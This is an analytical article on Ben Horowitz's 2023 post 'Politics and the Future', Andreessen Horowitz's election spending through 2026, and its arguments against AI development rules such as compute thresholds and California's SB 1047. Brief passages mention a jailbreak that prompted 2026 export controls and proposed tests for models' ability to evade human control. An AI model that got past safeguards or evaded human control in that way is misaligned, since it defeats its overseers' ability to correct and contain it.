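# Ben Horowitz's "Politics and the Future" and Andreessen Horowitz's political giving on technology policy

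## What the post said and how it was received

Ben Horowitz published the post "Politics and the Future" on 14 December 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the American venture capital firm he founded with Marc Andreessen in 2009. In fewer than 500 words, Horowitz announced that the firm would start backing and opposing political candidates based solely on technology policy. The technologies he named were artificial intelligence, crypto and biology.

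Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, is a venture capital firm, which pools money from investors to buy stakes in young companies. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023), published on the day of the post, noted that the firm was known for heavy investments in AI, biotechnology and crypto. Horowitz was thus asking for favourable policy in fields where his firm had invested, and much of the argument about the post concerns that overlap.

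The post is notable mainly for the spending that followed. By July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz were among the ten biggest donors of the American election cycle, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (2024). From 2025 they were main funders of Leading the Future, a campaign network focused on AI policy.

### The setting in late 2023

In mid-October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website. A few days later, *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) presented the manifesto as a challenge to pessimism about technology and described technology as a force for growth and abundance. Andreessen listed risk management, sustainability and tech ethics among the manifesto's "enemies". A columnist at Fortune (2023), who shared the wish for abundance, replied that these ideas need not block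 progress and can steer it towards what a society wants. Andreessen avoided placing techno-optimism on either political side, calling it "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with adherents on the left and the right. Two months later, Horowitz's post committed campaign money to the same outlook.

On 30 October, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Some of its reporting requirements depended on how much computing power a developer used to train a model.

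The crypto industry was in a longer and more bitter dispute with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. Many in the industry saw SEC chair Gary Gensler's efforts as hostile, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). The industry also needed to repair its reputation among politicians, because one of their most prolific recent donors had been Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. Legislation was now at stake too, since in July 2023 a House committee had for the first time sent several crypto bills to the full House.

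### How a company puts money into elections

Federal law bars American companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. Their owners and employees may personally give up to a limit, which was $3,300 per candidate per election in the 2023–24 cycle. A company may also sponsor a political action committee, or PAC, which collects donations from staff and gives to candidates, with limits on both.

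A super PAC is exempt from the caps on contributions as long as it does not give to a campaign or coordinate its spending with one. It may take unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against a candidate, which the law calls an "independent expenditure". Super PACs must disclose their donors in periodic reports to the Federal Election Commission, often some time after they receive the money.

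Most big super PACs exist to elect one party. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* argues that such groups distort policy little for their size, because a Democratic group backs Democrats regardless of their positions on particular issues. A single-issue fund gives candidates in both parties a reason to change their position on that issue. Horowitz's single-issue rule therefore matters more than a rich firm's decision to spend.

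Lobbying is separate from campaign giving. A lobbyist puts a client's case to legislators and officials already in office, and the lobbyist or firm must register and file quarterly reports. A firm can lobby for years without spending anything on elections, and a16z had been lobbying before it made its first large political donation.

### The text of the post

Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, starts from the claim that software has "eaten the world", a slogan of Andreessen's from 2011. He says governments want to regulate software because it now runs through every industry. In his view, the internet rules of the 1990s let an industry thrive while protecting consumers, whereas "misguided and politicized" rules on nuclear power can kill an industry and make climate change worse. He therefore accepts that some regulation is good, but he offers no test for telling good regulation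 from bad in advance.

Horowitz then announces that the firm will, "for the first time, get involved with politics by supporting candidates" who share its views on technology. His reason is that startups "need a voice". "Big Tech", the large established technology companies, is well represented in Washington, but he thinks it is more interested in preserving its monopolies and in regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

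Horowitz writes that the firm chooses candidates as "non-partisan, one issue voters". It is for any candidate who supports "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and against any who wants to "choke off important technologies".

Horowitz explains what this means in four statements of belief. The first is that America's best days lie ahead if it keeps its lead in technology, and that misguided regulation is the main threat to that lead. The second is that AI could raise living standards for all of humanity. He would require AI to behave within the law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". A FLOP is a single arithmetic step by a computer, and the computing used to train a model is measured in total FLOPs, so Horowitz is rejecting the kind of rules that Biden's order had just introduced.

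On crypto, Horowitz expects decentralised technologies to produce a fairer economy than either the current internet or the traditional financial system, and he wants "clear regulation" to drive out bad actors. On biology, he objects to the current rules, which he thinks regulators designed for the crude technologies of the industrial revolution. He argues that, with AI changing how researchers find and deliver treatments, existing "safety" measures (his quotation marks) risk harming far more people than they save.

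Horowitz wants different things from government in each field. He wants legislators to leave AI development alone, write new law for crypto, and loosen existing law in biology. These demands are linked by the firm's judgement of what helps each technology, which makes "one issue" a loose description of them.

The post ends by pledging that every penny the firm donates "will go to support like-minded candidates" and to oppose those who aim to kill the country's technological future.

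The post gave readers little basis for predicting the firm's next donation. Horowitz gives no sum and names no candidate, party or bill. Nor does he explain how to weigh a politician who is good on one technology and bad on another. Under his rule, the firm would both support and oppose a senator who backed the crypto bill that a16z wants but also favoured licences for developers of large AI models. The post treats politicians only as friends or enemies, while a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda*, from July 2024, recognises a class of politicians "somewhere in the middle".

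The post also leaves unclear who "we" refers to. Horowitz writes as if for the firm, but a standard notice at the foot of the page attributes the views in such posts to individual staff, not to a16z. "Every penny we donate" could mean only the firm's money or also the two founders' personal donations, and this ambiguity makes the pledge much harder to check later.

### What was new

Both founders had made political donations before. Horowitz and his wife Felicia gave nearly $300,000 to Democrats between 2008 and 2023, according to San Francisco Standard figures quoted in The Nerd Reich's *MAGA Ben Horowitz melts down at SF Standard profile*. Recipients included Barack Obama and the senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Cory Booker. Neither Horowitz nor his wife had given to a Republican until 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ben and Felicia Horowitz’s political pivot from liberal darlings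 to Trump backers*. Andreessen had supported both parties. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people and organisations, lists $250,000 from him to an account of the Democratic National Committee and $200,000 to Restore Our Future, the super PAC that supported the Republican Mitt Romney for president in 2012.

The firm was already lobbying in Washington, and its in-house lobbying registration took effect on 1 January 2023, according to U.S. Senate records. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* lists two lobbyists, Collin McCune, who had come from the staff of the House Financial Services Committee, and Colin Rom, a former adviser at the Food and Drug Administration. Their registered subjects include digital assets, AI legislation and the main statute on food and drugs, the same three fields that Horowitz wrote about. The firm spent $950,000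 on federal lobbying in 2023, The American Bazaar reported. Mathews (2023), in *A surprising number of lobbyists are pulling strings for Silicon Valley*, found that a16z's head of investor relations was also a registered lobbyist that year, but that registration is poor evidence of a political campaign because it was made under a little-known compliance rule that covers many employees of investment firms.

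Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC network. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, which tracks the group's donors and spending, dates a16z's first contribution, of $5 million, to 23 October 2023. That was more than seven weeks before Horowitz declared that the firm would get involved "for the first time". The firm gave another $14 million on 13 December, the day before the post. (Fairshake's filing dates the firm's payment to the 14th and the lines attributing it to the two founders to the 13th.) The filing that disclosed these payments came at the end of January 2024, so people who read the post when it was published could not have learned of them from the filing.

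The tracker lists the gifts under the founders' names, but the money came from the firm. According to a note later added to *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, which the firm's crypto arm, a16z crypto, published a week after Horowitz's post, the names appear in the federal database only to show who owns the company, and neither founder had given to Fairshake personally as of August 2024. The same announcement describes Horowitz's post as being about how a16z would become "more active" in supporting pro-technology candidates.

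"More active" is closer to the truth. The post announced a policy that the firm had already begun to carry out, and it cannot have caused the first gift to Fairshake. The new elements were the firm's use of its own money in elections, its open threat to oppose candidates as well as support them, and the scale of the giving. The $19 million that went to Fairshake in 2023 was twenty times what the firm spent on federal lobbying that year.

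All of that $19 million went to Fairshake, a group concerned only with crypto, although the post gives equal space to AI and biology. "We won't control how Fairshake spends our donation", a16z crypto wrote, so the promise about every penny depended from the start on Fairshake's choices.

### The first reactions

Some investors welcomed the post at once, including Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir who runs his own venture firm. Sriram Krishnan and David Ulevitch also welcomed it, but both were then partners at a16z, so their approval is little evidence of opinion outside the firm. The press was less enthusiastic. Capital Brief wrote that the firm wanted government support for its three fields "on their terms."

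MediaPost's *Silicon Valley Throws Its Pocketbook Into The Race*, a commentary in an advertising trade publication, described the news as Big Tech turning into "a pretty big PAC". Horowitz would reject the label, since his case rests on a conflict between Big Tech and startups. The columnist mainly worried that officials might attend to the future of technology and forget that technologies can also kill people. The post's passage on biology contains an answer, which is that caution also harms people if slow approval keeps a treatment from patients who need it. That is a fair point about medicine, but Horowitz gives no figures for it, and applying it to AI would require further argument.

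TechCrunch, the technology news site, objected to the "one issue" rule itself. It argued that technology policy is already partisan, so a donor can't be nonpartisan by caring only about technology, and that the rule ignores everything else a politician does in office. Reporting from that week supports the claim that technology policy is partisan, at least for crypto. Axios wrote on 18 December that crypto "has become a partisan issue", with the Biden administration averse to the industry and Republicans favourable to it.

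The best reply is that "non-partisan" describes how the firm chooses whom to support and does not imply an even split between the parties. A donor who applies the same test to every candidate may support more Republicans than Democrats without considering party. Fairshake's early record fits this reading. Of the nine members of Congress whom Axios named as having its support, five were Democrats and four were Republicans. That is a small sample, and it doesn't show how much money went toward supporting each member. A source close to Fairshake also said openly that it meant to pressure Democrats to choose between crypto owners and Gensler.

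The other half of TechCrunch's objection is harder to answer. Horowitz was at least open about ignoring the rest of a politician's record, as every single-issue donor does, but the post doesn't address the harm this could do. A politician who wins with the firm's help also votes on taxes, courts and wars.

Dave Karpf (2023), a scholar of digital politics at George Washington University, published the fullest criticism on 19 December in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*. He doubted that the post contained any news, because Andreessen had been donating for years, the firm had not said how much it would spend, and the two founders might simply want attention. The last suspicion was already out of date, because Axios had reported the day before that Fairshake and two affiliated groups had raised $78 million, with a16z among the donors.

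That correction does not affect Karpf's main argument, which is that a large company had declared it would spend money to support candidates who help its investments and oppose those who threaten them. "Show me a corporate PAC whose donations don't follow that pattern", he wrote. In his view, techno-optimism had always been political, in the sense that it includes demands for light regulation of what venture capitalists own and light taxes on what they earn.

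Horowitz's post gives grounds for a partial defence. An ordinary corporate PAC gives capped sums and seldom announces a rule or promises to campaign against anyone. The post also commits the firm to something narrower than its financial interest. It does not mention taxes on investment gains, the second of Karpf's two demands, so a gift made to lower taxes would break the pledge. This makes the pledge testable in a way that most corporate giving is not, but it does not show that the firm had any motive other than profit.

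Karpf also accused the firm of wanting rules for its competitors and none for itself. He noted that Andreessen's manifesto had named regulatory capture as an enemy and that Horowitz's post now insisted that plenty of regulation was appropriate, yet the portfolio the firm wanted to shield included Civitai and Axie Infinity. Civitai was a marketplace for AI models where, according to a 404 Media investigation, users could earn bounties for making pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent. Axie Infinity was an online game that paid players in crypto. Karpf called it a colossal Ponzi scheme that had seriously harmed thousands of people in the Philippines.

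In the post, Horowitz requests no new rule for Big Tech and exempts no a16z company from the rules he accepts. He says he supports laws on what AI systems do, which could apply to a site that pays for deepfakes, and "clear regulation" of crypto could apply to a game like Axie. But he never applies either principle to a company he has invested in, and he does not name the "bad actors." His firm, which would decide which candidates were being reasonable about them, had raised $7.6 billion to invest in crypto, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that the Washington Examiner later cited.

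## Is the firm a non-partisan, single-issue donor for startups?

In his December 2023 post, Horowitz claimed that the firm gives on one issue, favours no party, and speaks for startups. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, the owner of a fishing fleet might donate only to candidates who want higher catch limits. The owner would fund both parties if both had such candidates, but only Republicans if no one else wanted higher limits, and would be a single-issue donor either way. If the fleet were the largest on the coast, the owner might follow this rule without speaking for people with one boat, who might prefer limits that restrict large fleets.

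A Republican tilt in the firm's giving would therefore not refute the post. Donations to committees that pick candidates by party would be better evidence against it, as would continued support for a politician who had turned against the technologies the firm wants to protect. The claim about startups needs separate evidence, from cases where startups and a16z want different things.

### Who gave what to whom

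The firm and its founders gave about $63 million in the 2024 election cycle, according to New York Times figures repeated by the crypto news site Coinlive. Most of it went to the super PAC Fairshake. Fortune found in federal records that Fairshake had received $44 million by July 2024 from AH Capital Management, the firm's legal name. As in 2023, this was the firm's own money.

On 6 November 2024, the day after the general election, a16z put more than $23 million into crypto super PACs for the 2026 midterms. It promised to support legislators in both parties because crypto "isn't red or blue", according to an announcement quoted in Protos' *Andreessen Horowitz is already spending big on the 2026 midterms*. By May 2026, the firm and its founders had together given $115.5 million for the new cycle, and the New York Times ranked them as its largest known donor, ahead of George Soros at $102.9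 million and Elon Musk at $85 million, the Latin Times reported.

Musk easily overtook the two a16z founders. An AFP analysis, carried in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*, put his giving at over $365 million on 21 October and theirs, including their firm's, at just over $113 million. The $113 million is near the final figure but may not be it, because the last reports before the election stop at 14 October (Cameron 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*). It is slightly lower than the May figure, presumably because the two were counted differently, but it suggests that the founders gave little new money after the spring.

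The table combines AFP's breakdown with one gift to the Republican Party from the May figures in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount, 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light AI regulation | $50 million |
| Fairshake | Crypto | $46.8 million |
| MAGA Inc. | Donald Trump's super PAC | $12 million |
| Republican National Committee | The Republican Party | $0.9 million |

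The firm's money can be only partly separated from the founders'. The firm announced the first $23 million for Fairshake as its own. Andreessen and Horowitz each personally gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. Leading the Future received another $25 million in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) credited this to the two men, while Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) credited it to the firm and the two men together. The $900,000 for the Republican National Committee came from Andreessen. Engadget attributes the MAGA Inc. money to the firm and its founders without saying how much each gave.

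The pledge that "every penny we donate" would go to like-minded candidates doesn't cover Andreessen's gift to the Republican National Committee if "we" meant only the firm. If "we" included the founders, the gift is a clear exception, because the committee supports Republicans whatever their views on technology.

Giving to MAGA Inc. also fits poorly with a single-issue rule. Supporting Trump could follow from such a rule if he had the better technology policy, but he was not on the ballot in 2026, and the Constitution bars a third term. A super PAC can help a president's allies in Congress, but a gift to this one looks more like support for Trump than a choice among candidates by their views on AI or crypto.

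Even so, about $97 million of the $113 million went to the two recipients devoted to a single industry, so by that measure the firm has mostly been a single-issue donor.

The party balance depends heavily on whether one counts all the money or only the part with a party label. MarketWatch's *These 10 megadonors have spent a total of $1 billion* (2026) reports that OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, credits each founder with $55.78 million in gifts to outside groups. OpenSecrets classes 12.4% of that as going to Republican or right-leaning groups and 0.1% to Democratic or left-leaning ones, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one. Almost all the rest went to groups that it places on neither side.

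The New York Times list labelled the founders "Republican" in August, according to a copy posted as RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). That label is weaker evidence of partisanship than it looks, because donors get one after giving at least $10 million to a party's committees, as Zdun and Schleifer (2026) explain in *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026*, a Spanish presentation of the newspaper's final list. The gift to MAGA Inc. is enough to qualify, even if the donor also gives heavily to groups that fund both parties.

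Direct gifts to candidates matter little at this scale because the legal limit is $3,500 per election. The money supports candidates through super PACs' advertising, and the crypto groups' spending leans Republican. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $125.5 million spent to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats. AI groups spent more to help Democrats, $50.2 million against $28.8 million, but those totals include rivals of Leading the Future, so they are weak evidence about a16z's share. The crypto figures also include other donors' money, but they show that a gift to a nominally neutral group can mostly help one party.

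### "Little Tech" and the endorsement of Trump

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", which restated the 2023 pledge more firmly. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to Big Tech. They promised to judge politicians only by their stance on startups, "regardless of party", and to stay out of other fights.

The founders also widened the issue. a16z now objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. The founders complained that regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups and that defence procurement favoured incumbents. They asked for regulatory reform in health care, education and housing, more nuclear power, and more high-skilled immigration. All of this can matter to a startup, but a donor with such a long list can find a reason to support or oppose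 almost anyone, so "one issue" does little to limit its choice.

Eleven days later the founders endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast. Horowitz called Trump "the right choice" for Little Tech and apologised to his mother, whom he expected to be angry. Their three main reasons, as Fortune reported the next day, were taxes, AI and crypto.

On AI, they objected to Biden's executive order, which Trump had promised to repeal. Andreessen said the order would create a cartel of large developers. On crypto, they accused the SEC of trying to crush the industry through enforcement. Both reasons fit the 2023 post. The Senate had voted 60–38 to overturn an SEC bulletin on crypto, with support from Democrats, including their leader Chuck Schumer, but Biden vetoed the measure. A donor who judged candidates only on crypto could therefore reasonably support some Democrats for Congress and Trump for president.

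The Biden administration proposed a 25% annual tax on people worth more than $100 million that would include their unrealised gains. Andreessen called it "the final straw for me". He argued that a founder whose company rises in value on paper would owe tax in cash and would have to keep selling shares to pay it. He also expected the $100 million threshold to fall over time, and said that venture capital firms like his would cease to exist.

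The first part of that is a real argument about startups, because a founder can be rich on paper and have little cash. But the tax would still have fallen on very wealthy people, including Andreessen and Horowitz. The 2023 post did not mention taxes, so the reason that tipped Andreessen towards Trump fell outside the firm's one issue as the post defined it. That reason was covered only by the agenda he and Horowitz had published eleven days before.

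Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, argued that the new wording disguises an unchanged purpose. He described a16z as an investment portfolio whose politics follow from what it owns. On this view, it wants crypto to regulate itself because it owns crypto companies, and it wants the government not to interfere with AI because it owns AI companies. He added that the founders are not consistent libertarians, because they also want the government to buy from their companies, and the agenda's passage on defence procurement supports this. The argument's weakness is that it could explain nearly anything the firm did. An investor in AI who sincerely believed that AI regulation was harmful would act in the same way, so separating self-interest from belief requires a case where they would lead to different behaviour.

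### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration did something close to what the founders had feared from Biden. On 12 June Anthropic shut off its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the administration placed export controls on them. A jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) prompted the controls; Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reported it to the government. The administration then got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT 5.6. This account comes from technology blogger Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), which links to CNN's reports of both events.

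Masnick wrote about the founders again two weeks later, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). He wrote that they had endorsed Trump partly to stop the government from holding back large AI models, but were silent ("crickets") now that Trump was doing so himself. He concluded that they had wanted access and power all along, and that policy was a pretext.

Masnick's evidence for the motive is the 2024 podcast, in which the founders complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden and that SEC chair Gary Gensler had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump and of their friendship with the family. Masnick also says that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but in the exchange he quotes, Andreessen says only that they "confirmed" the platform's AI passage with Trump.

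Investors press for policy in meetings, so wanting one doesn't show that the founders were indifferent to policy. They had also met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so the administration they turned against had given them a good deal of access, though not to the president himself. The events of 2026 are a better test, because by then the founders had the access and the policy went against them.

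The firm had plenty of access to the White House. Trump had named Andreessen to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March, and Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, advised the White House on AI until June. The Revolving Door Project, a group that criticises corporate influence on government, cites a former White House official who told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, could veto any proposal on AI. If that was true, the firm let the June restrictions through. But it may have objected and lost, which would mean it had less influence than the official believed. The firm's public silence doesn't show which happened.

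The founders' silence on the restrictions is not well established. The claim rests on Masnick's observation, and it is hard to prove that two men who constantly talk in public said nothing anywhere. Two weeks earlier, Masnick had made a different charge, that Trump-supporting investors in general were "cheering on" the restrictions. The founders' donations don't settle the matter either. Their MAGA Inc. total was $12 million in May and still $12 million in October, and after the restrictions they did not visibly reward Trump or move their money to the other side.

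A defender could say that the founders had no reason to protest. Horowitz said in the 2024 podcast, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A jailbreak of a powerful model is such an event, while Biden's order set reporting duties based on computing power before any harm had occurred. This distinction is fair in the Anthropic case, but it is a weaker defense of their silence when a government decides in advance which models companies may release. Masnick cites a Reuters report that officials were pressing for such reviews, and he says Meta was the only American developer of frontier models that refused them. Andreessen sits on Meta's board. Nobody has shown what he advised, but it would be odd to assume he was content with the policy while a company he helps direct was resisting it.

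The episode also distinguishes Masnick's explanation from Karpf's. Duong (2026), a researcher at the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. If the firm's politics depended only on its portfolio, it should have protested limits on an OpenAI model. If the firm did stay silent, that fits better with Masnick's view that the founders valued being close to the president more than their investments. However, a limit on the biggest developers might also have helped smaller AI companies in which the firm has stakes.

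### Who speaks for startups

Engadget reports that the firm manages more than $100 billion, but its size doesn't prevent it from representing small companies, just as a large trade union can represent workers. A venture capital firm makes money when startups succeed, so their interests overlap widely. Startups also need someone to represent them. The firm's founders argued in the Little Tech Agenda that startups "do not show up in Washington D.C." the way big companies do, which is true of most firms with ten employees.

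Acquisitions are one issue where the interests divide. In the agenda, a16z's founders complain that regulators block large companies from buying startups. Karpf's explanation is that investors get paid when Big Tech buys a startup. The acquired startup gains too, and the hope of such a sale is part of why people start and fund companies. Other startups lose, because they must then compete with a larger Google or Meta. Startups therefore don't share a single interest on this question, and a16z takes the side that pays its investors.

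Andreessen's seat on Meta's board makes the problem worse. Masnick's description of Meta as the company most opposed to little tech is rhetoric, but directors have a legal duty to serve their company's interests, so Andreessen has obligations to Meta when it and a young competitor want different rules.

On AI, the firm's allies make it harder to describe the firm as a donor for startups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, half as much as the a16z founders gave. In the podcast, Horowitz had mocked Biden's officials for assuming that only a few companies would be able to field large models. His firm owns part of OpenAI, which is one of those companies, and he and Brockman now fund the same campaign network.

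The firm's best answer is that small companies and OpenAI can want the same law for different reasons. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", Andreessen wrote in November 2025, and a company with two lawyers would struggle more with fifty sets of rules than a company with two hundred lawyers. But supporting a policy that helps both doesn't show which the firm would choose if their interests conflicted. A rule that burdened only the largest developers would be a better test, and the firm's record on such rules belongs in the discussion of its views on regulation.

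John O'Farrell, the first general partner the founders hired from outside, rejected the firm's political giving altogether in a June 2026 New York Times essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026). The essay carries some weight because he helped lead three startups and joined a16z in 2010. It does not say when or why he left, so it does not support the headline of Wilkins's *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*, which implies that he left in horror at his colleagues' politics. O'Farrell calls them former partners and friends and writes that none of his criticism is personal.

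O'Farrell charges that Leading the Future exists "to intimidate politicians who appear to engage too aggressively" with how to govern AI. He points to its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored an AI law and ran for Congress. The attack ads hardly mentioned AI, and O'Farrell thinks other legislators will conclude that anyone who takes up the subject will be next. If he is right, the money is used to deter legislators, which neither "non-partisan" nor "one issue" describes. Horowitz's promise to support candidates with an optimistic view of technology suggests making a case for that view to voters, but ads about other subjects can defeat an opponent without making it.

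O'Farrell also objects to the $3 million that Public First Action, a rival group backed by Anthropic executives and others, spent to help Bores, because he thinks political spending on this scale is toxic whoever does it. He would rather the money went to university courses on AI for politicians and the public, or to research into sharing AI's economic gains. He partly shares his old partners' worry about regulation, writing that bad regulation could hobble the technology and that some politicians' attempts to regulate it have been ill-informed.

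## Regulating what AI does, not how it is built

Horowitz's one concrete proposal on AI was to apply the law to what AI does and leave its mathematics, computing power and research methods unregulated. Under this rule, a prosecutor could charge someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, a civil rights agency could pursue an employer whose hiring software discriminates, and a company that sells a dangerous AI tool could be liable under product law. But the government could not make developers report how much computing power they use, get a licence, or pass a test before releasing a model.

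The firm takes a broad view of what counts as a licence. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said in a16z's spring 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* that he counts as "licensing" any rule that requires a model to reach a set score on a government benchmark before release. He also objects to voluntary certification if it comes with protection from lawsuits, because startups that struggled with the process would miss a benefit that their larger rivals got.

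### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties for any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Engineers estimate that figure with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

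If a developer trains a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the duties apply. The developer would then have to tell the government about the training, its protection of the parameters against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold is arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, because a third more text does not make a model suddenly dangerous.

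The order did not cap computing or require anyone to get permission, so it was much milder than a licensing requirement. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but lawmakers kept its 10^26 threshold. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, finds the threshold in the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and in a bipartisan House draft of June 2026.

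### The argument for regulating use

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) is the firm's fullest defence of the principle. Its premises are that harm comes from use, that existing law already covers use, and that rules on development fall hardest on small companies.

Perault supports the first premise by comparing AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but legislators don't write a separate code for making hammers. They do write such codes for medicines and aircraft, so his claim that governments have long regulated how people use technology, "not how it's made", is too general. His argument depends on whether an AI model is more like a hammer or a medicine.

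Some of the dangers also arise before any customer uses the model. A thief could steal its parameters, or the developer could lose control of it while using it internally. And if a developer publishes the parameters, it can't recall the copies after someone finds a dangerous use. The firm seems to accept part of this. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from late 2025, suggests that a government office test models for help with biological and nuclear attacks and for "the ability to evade human control", a danger that comes from the model rather than from a criminal who uses it.

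a16z's reply is that policy should address only "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other tools. That is a sensible standard, but someone has to measure the added danger, and the measurement is most useful before release.

The second premise is strong for ordinary crime, because the statutes on fraud, discrimination and unfair trade contain no exception for AI. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and more resources to apply them. In a left-wing magazine article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) also urged legislators to use existing laws.

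This argument is much weaker for catastrophes. A court can make a company pay for a discriminatory hiring tool, but it can't undo an epidemic, and no company can pay more in damages than it is worth. Perault says the prospect of liability also makes companies take precautions. It does, but a company that could cause a trillion dollars of damage and lose at most a hundred billion has too little reason to be careful.

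Governments can also intervene when there are no rules on development, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that even if the decision was right, officials had to improvise with powers that weren't designed for advanced AI, and the company got no due process. A law on development can at least give developers notice and a procedure.

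Another objection is that developers don't reliably restrain themselves. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments within two years.

The third premise, that small companies struggle most with compliance, is true of any rule that applies to everyone. But a threshold of 10^26 operations limits a rule to developers that can spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run. The state laws also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

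Critics of thresholds reply that compute is a poor measure of risk. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can transfer much of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models, and if legislators lower it to include them, it will start to cover startups.

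Legislators can soften that dilemma. The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The House draft would have a federal office recommend new definitions every year. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. If compute is a bad proxy for danger, the natural remedy is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. Perault would accept such tests if startups could choose among many affordable benchmarks, but he opposes making release depend on passing one.

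### The internet and nuclear power

Horowitz's post supports the principle by citing 1990s internet rules as a success and nuclear power as a failure. Perault develops the internet example. Legislators did not regulate TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data over the internet, or the protocols for email and websites, but held people responsible for what they did online. However, TCP/IP only moves data, whereas a language model can write the malicious program that someone sends.

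The internet example also fits badly with the idea of strict liability for use. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Many people credit the industry's growth partly to that protection. But a16z insists in its roadmap that AI "should not serve as a liability shield", so on this point the firm is asking for a stricter policy than the one Horowitz praised.

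Encryption, which the post does not mention, is a better example for Horowitz. For much of the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software, so companies sold weakened versions abroad. This was close to regulating mathematics, and it left ordinary users less secure while foreign programmers wrote their own strong encryption. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

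Nuclear power is a fair example of regulated development, because the United States licenses the design, construction and operation of reactors. Safety rules made plants slower and more expensive to build, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide, so Horowitz is right that building fewer of them made climate change worse. But regulation was only part of the reason fewer were built. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive.

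The nuclear industry's history is also a reason not to rely on lawsuits. Since 1957 a federal law has capped what the industry owes after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the worst case. Congress chose to license a technology that could cause a disaster on that scale before it was used and to limit liability afterwards, which is the reverse of what a16z wants for AI.

### California's SB 1047

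The first big test of the principle was SB 1047, a California bill from state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

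Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, called SB 1047 a "regressive tax on AI innovation" and "blatant regulatory capture" in the firm's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*. He predicted that most startups would have to leave for friendlier states or countries, and he wanted rules on high-risk applications and malicious users instead. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, a16z argued that the bill would hinder investment and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the industry's way.

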